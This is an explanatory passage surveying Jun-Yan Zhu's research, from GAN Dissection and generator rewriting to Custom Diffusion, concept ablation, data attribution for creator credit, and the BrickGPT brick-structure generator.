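GauGAN gets its labels from the user. At MIT, Zhu also studied generators trained on photographs without labels, to find out whether they had internal parts for things like trees and doors. David Bau led this project. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied Progressive GANs, a type of generator developed by NVIDIA. They used versions trained on scenes such as churches, kitchens and conference rooms.

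A layer of such a generator has several hundred units, each of which produces a coarse grid of activations. To see whether a unit corresponds to trees, the team enlarged its grid to the size of the picture and marked the places where the activation was above a threshold. They then ran a separate recognition network on the picture to mark the trees, and compared the two areas:

overlap = area marked by both / area marked by either

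One unit in the dining-room generator matched tables with an overlap of 0.34, although the tables varied in colour, shape and viewpoint. Units that matched objects were mostly in the middle layers. The first layer had almost none, and units in the late layers matched materials, edges and colours.

As a check, the team asked people to name what each of 512 units in a living-room generator responded to. People mostly agreed on a word for 201 of them, fewer than half. The automatic method gave a confident label to 154 of those 201, and most raters judged 149 of the labels accurate.

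A unit that is active wherever there are trees might still have no part in drawing them. The team therefore set groups of units to zero, or forced them to a high value, and measured the difference:

effect = average amount of tree with units on − average amount of tree with units off

Because objects usually depended on several units, they searched for the set with the largest combined effect. Switching off 20 of 512 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms, depending on which 20 they chose. Tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggested that a generator learns to treat some objects as optional and others as part of what defines the scene.

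The effect of switching units on also depended on context. When the team activated the door units at a spot on a church wall, the generator added a door that matched the building's size, angle and material. The same change in the sky or on a tree produced no door. Later layers evidently suppressed the signal, but the team could not explain how.

The method could also repair a generator. A person could pick out 20 units responsible for visible flaws in about ten minutes. Switching these off lowered FID from 43.16 to 27.14, and people preferred the repaired image 72.4% of the time. Switching off 20 random units made no difference. The test used images in which the faulty units were especially active, so the improvement in a typical image would be smaller.

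### Rewriting a rule

Switching units off can remove an object but not replace it with something new. By 2020 Zhu was at Adobe Research. He co-authored *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which changed the generator's weights so that an edit would apply to every picture it made afterwards.

Their method treats one layer as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. A key k is the list of features at one location, for instance those typical of the top of a horse's head. The value v is the pattern that the layer draws there, and the weights W connect the two:

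v ≈ Wk

To put hats on horses, the weights must give a new value v′ (a hat) for the key k′ (a horse's head) while disturbing the other pairs as little as possible. Minimising the total squared error on the old pairs, on condition that the new pair is exact, gives

W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k′)ᵀ

W₀ holds the old weights, and C summarises how the layer's features normally vary together. The direction of the change, C⁻¹k′, depends only on where the new rule should apply. Λ determines what the layer draws there. If the layer did nothing but multiply by W, the condition W₁k′ = v′ would give

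Λ = (v′ − W₀k′) / (k′ᵀC⁻¹k′)

and the output for any other key k would change by Λ(k′ᵀC⁻¹k). This is close to zero when k has little in common with k′, so the sky and the grass stay as they were. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, so the program finds Λ by a numerical search but keeps the same direction.

To put hats on horses, the user copies a rider's helmet from one generated picture, pastes it onto a horse in another, and marks a few more horses' heads to show where the change should apply. The update takes about eight seconds on one graphics card, and from then on the generator draws horses with hats.

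Bau and colleagues tested the method on a generator of church images by replacing domes with spires. The method changed 92% of dome pixels correctly, compared with 41% when they fine-tuned all the weights on the same examples, and it altered the rest of the picture far less. It was less successful at turning domes into trees, changing 49% of dome pixels correctly, compared with 10% for fine-tuning. People judged the original church images more realistic than those with new spires in 63.8% of comparisons.

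The church generator had also learned to produce text like the watermarks on stock photographs. In 1,000 images, the team counted 64 watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Switching off 30 units, as in GAN Dissection, removed all the middle ones but left six at the bottom. Switching off 60 units left four and began to distort the buildings. Rewriting removed all the watermarks, even though its target was a single image cleaned by switching off 30 units.

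The most surprising edit reversed how a kitchen generator handled light. Originally, adding windows to a wall brightened the reflections on the table. After the team changed one layer in a single direction, adding windows dimmed the reflections. This is good evidence that at least this generator stored the relationship between windows and reflections in a form that people can locate and change.

Artists had already altered generators' weights by hand. For his 2018 series *Neural Glitch*, Mario Klingemann randomly changed, deleted or swapped the weights of trained GANs. The survey *Active Divergence with Generative Deep Learning* (2021) groups this work with Bau's method, which made it possible to target such changes.

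### The Swapping Autoencoder and Photoshop

To edit a user's own photograph, rather than rewrite a generator, a program first has to find a latent vector that reproduces the photograph. This search had been slow since iGAN. In *Swapping Autoencoder for Deep Image Manipulation*, Park, Zhu and colleagues (2020) avoided it by training an encoder together with the generator. Park did much of the work as an intern at Adobe Research.

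The encoder turns a photograph into two codes. The structure code is a grid, so it can record where things are. The texture code is a single list of 2,048 numbers with no positions, which suits it to overall appearance. During training, the generator has to reproduce each photograph from its own codes and also make a convincing picture from the structure of one photograph and the texture of another:

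Total = L_rec + 0.5 · L_GAN,rec + 0.5 · L_GAN,swap + L_patch

L_rec is the pixel difference between a photograph and its reconstruction. The next two terms are adversarial losses for the reconstruction and the hybrid. L_patch is meant to make one code represent texture, which the adversarial losses would not do by themselves. A second discriminator compares small patches of the hybrid with patches of the photograph that supplied the texture, and the generator has to make them indistinguishable.

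The Swapping Autoencoder encoded and reconstructed a photograph in about 0.1 seconds, compared with 96 seconds for the search used with StyleGAN2, a leading GAN at the time. In a test on churches, faces and waterfalls, its hybrids fooled people 31.0% of the time, where 50% would be perfect. StyleGAN2 scored 24.4%, and a method designed for transferring photographic style scored 28.6%, too close to the Swapping Autoencoder to say which was better. Users could also add snow gradually to a mountain by shifting its texture code along the average difference between ten snowy and summer photographs. Regular patterns, such as a striped bedsheet, remained difficult.

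Photoshop's Landscape Mixer, which Adobe released on 26 October 2021, does something very similar. It blends two landscape photographs or changes the season with sliders, according to Adobe's *Blend images and change seasons with the Photoshop Landscape Mixer Neural Filter* (2022). Park's project page for the Swapping Autoencoder describes the feature as "inspired" by the research, but it is unclear from that wording how much of the original method is in the product.

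Landscape Mixer belongs to Neural Filters, a set of AI tools that Adobe had introduced in Photoshop a year earlier. Digital Camera World's *How to mix up your landscapes in Adobe Photoshop* called Landscape Mixer's results "impressive yet far from perfect". Not all of the tools in the set are based on Zhu's research. Smart Portrait, which changes facial expressions and gaze direction, uses StyleGAN2, according to NVIDIA's *Taking It to the MAX*.

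## Carnegie Mellon: customising image models, removing concepts and crediting training data

At Carnegie Mellon, Zhu kept working on tools for making pictures, but his group also began to study what a model's developers owe to the people whose pictures train it, a question that GauGAN and the Photoshop filters had not addressed. According to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, his Generative Intelligence Lab continues the earlier work by studying how to give creators more control over a model's output and how they can adapt existing models to new styles. The lab also studies how generated data can improve computer vision and robotics. Its newer work asks how creators can opt in or out of a model at any time, and how to credit those who opt in.

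### Zhu's views on consent and payment

In *Ensuring Data Ownership in Generative Visual Models*, slides for a guest lecture at MIT, Zhu objected that generative models use the work of artists, photographers and other creators without their consent or payment. He pointed out that platforms for creative content routinely pay contributors for their work and let them withdraw it. Both are harder with a generative model, because customers see only the generated pictures and the training pictures are entangled in the model's weights.

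In a March 2025 talk at Carnegie Mellon, *Enabling Collaboration between Creators and Generative Models*, Zhu argued that creators and generative models can coexist if creators keep control of both the creative process and their data. In the abstract he also asked whether the models will make creators' jobs obsolete and whether creators should stop sharing work publicly.

In Carnegie Mellon University's *Addressing Copyright, Compensation Issues in Generative AI* (2023), Zhu said that researchers in the field are responsible for dealing with the social issues it raises. He called technology "only one aspect" and said that legislation and the regulation of AI also need more work, but he did not back a particular law.

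### Custom Diffusion: teaching a model a new object

*Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Kumari, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced Custom Diffusion, a method that uses as few as four photographs to train a text-to-image model to draw a specific subject, such as the user's own dog. Nupur Kumari, the first author, was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon and did part of the work as an intern at Adobe.

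The method fine-tunes Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model with public weights. The team first retrained all the weights on a new object and measured how far each had moved. The largest changes were in the cross-attention layers, which connect the words of the prompt to places in the picture and hold only 5% of the weights. Each of these layers calculates

Q = W_q f,  K = W_k c,  V = W_v c

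output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Here f holds the features of the partly generated picture, c holds the features of the prompt, and d is the length of each query. The match between Q and K determines how strongly each place in the picture responds to each word, and V determines what the word contributes there. The prompt enters only through W_k and W_v, so Custom Diffusion trains just these two matrices in each layer, about 3% of the model. It also learns a made-up word, V*, so that a user can ask for "a V* dog" wearing sunglasses.

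Training on so few photographs can distort how the model depicts words it has already learned. After being trained on pictures of a moongate, a circular garden gate, a model without safeguards generated moongates when asked for a photo of the moon. The team largely prevented this by adding 200 real pictures with similar captions to the training data.

Custom Diffusion takes about six minutes to train on two graphics cards and needs 75 MB of storage for each new object. DreamBooth, a rival method that retrains the whole diffusion network, took about an hour on four cards and needed 3 GB. People preferred Custom Diffusion's pictures to DreamBooth's in 53.5% of comparisons for matching the prompt and 56.6% for resembling the object. Those margins are small, so the stronger argument for Custom Diffusion is that it needs less time, hardware and storage.

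Users can also combine two separately trained objects in about two seconds. The program finds weights that give the new words their trained values while changing the results for about 1,000 ordinary captions as little as possible. This is essentially the calculation that put hats on horses in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*. Some combinations failed, including a pet cat with a pet dog, and so did many attempts with three or more new objects.

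Custom Diffusion can also learn an artist's style, in one case from 13 pictures. The two artists in the paper, Mia Tang and Aaron Hertzmann, had shared their work with the team, but the method would work just as well without an artist's permission.

During this period, Zhu also co-wrote SDEdit, which turns a user's rough drawing into a finished picture. According to his MIT slides, Stable Diffusion's image-to-image feature uses it. He also co-wrote GigaGAN (2023), a large GAN that generates pictures from text. It is unclear how much GigaGAN or Custom Diffusion contributed to Firefly, Adobe's image generator. In its Packard Fellowship announcement, Carnegie Mellon University described Zhu's co-authored work as the foundation for image tools at Adobe and NVIDIA, but did not mention Firefly.

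### Concept ablation: making "Grumpy Cat" mean "cat"

By contrast, an artist who wants to opt out needs a model to stop producing something. Retraining without the artist's pictures would work, but it takes far too much computation to repeat for every request. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) proposed concept ablation, which fine-tunes the model so that it no longer produces a chosen object, style or memorised picture. They wrote that every creator should have the right to opt out at any time, for any image they have made.

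The team chose what the model should draw in place of the target. For Grumpy Cat, a cat famous from internet memes, the replacement, or anchor, is "cat". They had first tried reversing training to make the model worse at drawing the target, but the model drifted towards producing noise, and its pictures of similar things deteriorated.

To prepare the training data, ChatGPT writes 200 prompts about cats, and the model generates 1,000 pictures from them. The program then makes a second copy of each prompt with "cat" changed to "Grumpy Cat". In each training step, it adds noise to one of the cat pictures and has the model predict that noise twice, once with each prompt. It adjusts the weights to reduce

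L = average of w · ‖P(x, "cat") − P(x, "Grumpy Cat")‖ + λ · L_cat

P is the model's prediction, x is the noisy picture and w is a weight that depends on the amount of noise. The program treats the "cat" prediction as fixed, so only the "Grumpy Cat" prediction moves towards it. L_cat is the ordinary training loss on cat pictures with cat captions. Without it, training could change what the model draws for cats in general, because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat".

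A simpler version was trained as usual on random cat pictures captioned "Grumpy Cat". It learned more slowly and did worse on Nemo, the cartoon fish.

The process takes about five minutes per concept. The team tested it on 16 targets:

- four characters: Grumpy Cat, Snoopy, Nemo and R2D2
- the styles of Van Gogh, Dalí, Monet and Greg Rutkowski, a living artist
- eight pictures that Stable Diffusion had memorised from its training data

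For characters and styles, they measured the results with CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text. After ablation, the pictures matched the anchor instead of the target. The models could mostly still produce related concepts. For example, a model without R2D2 could still draw BB8, another Star Wars robot. The team saw slight damage to some related concepts, such as Monet's style after they removed Van Gogh's. Removing all four characters, or all four styles, from one model gave similar results.

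Before ablation, an average of 60.1% of the images generated from the eight captions were close copies of a memorised training picture. Afterwards, 0.3% were. One caption, a headline about a video game trailer, went from producing a copy every time to never producing one. But the team tested the same captions it had used as targets in training, so the results don't show whether other wording could bring the pictures back.

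The loss changes what the model does with a phrase and does not directly erase the picture behind it. After the team removed Van Gogh, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his painting. Misspellings were also a problem when the team changed only the stored meaning of the words, but changing the cross-attention layers mostly fixed this. *Unmasking the Veil* (2024), which re-examined the method, found that it worked less well when the target was far from the anchor.

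Later studies found that removed concepts can sometimes return. Kumari and colleagues had already acknowledged that their method offers no guarantee. Their answer to the *Starry Night* problem is to remove the title as well once someone notices it. They have no such answer for users who hold the model's weights, because those users can teach it the concept again with tools such as Custom Diffusion. In his MIT slides, Zhu listed "Has it really been removed?" among the method's limitations, along with how many concepts it can remove. Concept ablation is therefore more useful as an opt-out when a company keeps its model on its own servers than when anyone can download the model.

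### Data attribution: which pictures influenced this one?

Creators who opt in need a way to get credit. Data attribution estimates which training images most influenced a generated image. Sheng-Yu Wang, another of Zhu's doctoral students, led three papers on it. In 2023 Wang told Carnegie Mellon University that the eventual goal is to pay data owners fairly.

The first difficulty in crediting training data is that nobody knows which training images influenced an ordinary generated picture, so there is nothing to test a method against. In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) created cases where some of the influential images are known. They used Custom Diffusion to teach Stable Diffusion one new object or style, then generated pictures of it, which the added photographs must have influenced. They repeated this to make more than 18,000 customised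 models and over four million pictures.

An attribution method then had to find the added photographs among a million random images from LAION, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion. The team measured the share of the added photographs that appeared in the method's top ten results. Existing networks for comparing pictures found 19% to 55% for objects and 17% to 23% for styles, compared with about 0.001% for random guessing. A network built to describe artistic style did worse than several general ones, even on styles. Further training on the new test cases improved the results, including for kinds of objects and artists left out of that training.

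Wang and colleagues also turned the similarity scores into percentages, which estimate how likely each picture is to be one of the influences. In one example from Zhu's slides, the top match among 400 million training pictures scored 1.75%, and the next seven scored between 1.1% and 1.6%. It would be premature to pay people based on these percentages. The team developed the method using models trained many times on a few added pictures, and it was less clear that it worked for models customised on 1,000 unrelated pictures. The test also doesn't account for the original training data, which influences every result.

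Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, started from a stricter definition. A set of training pictures is influential if a model trained from scratch without them can no longer produce the generated picture. Searching for such a set directly would take an impossible number of training runs. Making the model forget each training picture in turn, and checking the effect on the generated one, would still be very slow. The team reversed this. They made the model forget the generated picture g, then checked which training pictures it had become worse at reproducing:

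θ′ = θ + (α/N) · F⁻¹ ∇L(g, θ)

influence of training picture z = L(z, θ′) − L(z, θ)

θ stands for the model's weights, L is its training loss, N is the number of training pictures and α sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇L points in the direction that makes the model worse at g. F estimates how much each weight matters for the rest of the training data, so dividing by it keeps the important weights nearly still. Without this protection, the method did no better than choosing pictures at random. It also worked best when the team changed only W_k and W_v, the same matrices as in Custom Diffusion.

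To check the results, the team used a smaller model trained on about 118,000 captioned photographs from the MSCOCO collection. For each of 110 generated pictures, they removed the 500 highest-scoring training pictures, 0.42% of the total, and trained a new model from scratch. They repeated this with 1,000 and 4,000 pictures removed, and for every competing method. This test provides much better evidence than the 2023 one because it measures the effect of removing pictures from the original training data.

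The unlearning method raised the loss on the generated pictures more than any competing method. Its lead over D-TRAK, which estimates influence by comparing how different pictures would change the model's weights, was within the margin of error. D-TRAK's choices changed the generated pictures more when the team compared the old and new versions pixel by pixel. The unlearning method scores each picture separately, so it can miss pictures that matter only in combination.

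Its main practical problem was speed. Generating a picture took 21.5 seconds, but one query took over two hours because the program had to check every training picture. Image services typically charge 5 to 10 cents a picture, so the search would cost far more than the service earned from the picture.

In the NeurIPS conference paper *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to imitate the slow method. They generated 5,000 pictures and used an improved version of the slow method to rank 10,000 similar training pictures for each. The network learned to turn pictures and captions into vectors so that the most influential training pictures lie closest to the generated one. Attribution then needs only a quick search for nearby vectors.

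The table gives results from the same retraining test. Its last two columns show, in thousandths, how much the loss on the generated picture rose after the team removed each method's top choices.

| Method | Time per query | Storage | 500 removed | 4,000 removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | – | – | 3.51 | 3.47 |
| Similarity search before training | 18.6 ms | 578 MB | 4.88 | 8.02 |
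| Fast attribution | 18.7 ms | 354 MB | 5.28 | 9.35 |
| D-TRAK | 46.7 s | 30 GB | 5.44 | 9.59 |
| Unlearning, 2024 version | 2.28 hours | 438 MB | 5.57 | 9.78 |
| Unlearning, improved | 2.28 hours | 1.9 GB | 5.83 | 10.70 |

Fast attribution is about 2,500 times faster than D-TRAK and more than 400,000 times faster than unlearning. With 500 pictures removed, it keeps about three quarters of the improved method's advantage over random choice. Plain similarity search keeps nearly 60% of that advantage, so the extra training gives a useful but moderate gain.

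The team also applied the method to Stable Diffusion, but retraining that model would have taken too much computation, so they could check only whether the fast method agreed with the slow one. Agreement doesn't show that either is right. On this model, the slow method also tended to favour training pictures with similar captions, and the fast method needed text features to match its results.

The biggest problem with using the fast method to pay creators is that it learns only the order of the pictures, not how much more credit one deserves than another. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation, and note that their method also inherits any mistakes the slow one makes.

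### Brick structures that stand up

The lab's work on control has also moved from pictures to physical objects. *Generating Physically Stable and Buildable Brick Structures from Text* (Pun, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduced BrickGPT, which designs models made of Lego-style bricks from a written description. Zhu was the senior author, and Ava Pun, Kangle Deng and Ruixuan Liu contributed equally.

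BrickGPT uses a language model, a small version of Meta's LLaMA with about a billion parameters. The model writes text one piece at a time, so the team turned each design into text, with one line per brick, starting from the bottom layer. Each line gives the brick's length, width and position on a grid of 20 × 20 × 20 cells. The team fine-tuned the model on more than 47,000 stable structures with descriptions written by GPT-4o. A program had built the structures from 3D models of about 28,000 objects, such as chairs and guitars.

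Even after this training, the model sometimes produced designs that would collapse, so the team added two kinds of check. The first is run each time the model proposes a brick, and checks that the brick is one of eight standard types, lies inside the grid and doesn't overlap another brick. If the brick fails, the model tries again.

The program checks stability only once the design is complete, because many sound structures are unstable halfway through. It looks for a set of forces, including gravity and the grip between studs, that would keep every brick still. Each brick then gets a score:

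s = (F_T − D) / F_T

F_T is the most friction a connection can provide, and D is the most that any of the brick's connections needs. If a connection can hold 1 newton and the brick needs 0.3, the score is 0.7. The score is zero if the brick needs more than the connection can hold, or if no set of forces keeps it still. When any brick scores zero, the program removes the unstable bricks and everything placed after them, and the model continues from there. Analysing a structure of fewer than 200 bricks takes about 0.35 seconds.

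Pun and colleagues reported that BrickGPT did better than both language models without the special training and methods that first generate a 3D shape. People built some of the designs by hand, and robot arms assembled others. The range of designs is still narrow, since the training objects came from 21 categories and every brick is a rectangular block of the same height.

The paper won the Marr Prize, the best paper award at the 2025 International Conference on Computer Vision (IEEE Computer Society, *ICCV Paper Awards*). A later system, *BrickWright* (2026), uses a language-model agent to write Python code that places parts from a catalogue. The system checks for collisions and floating parts but leaves stability, BrickGPT's central problem, to future work.
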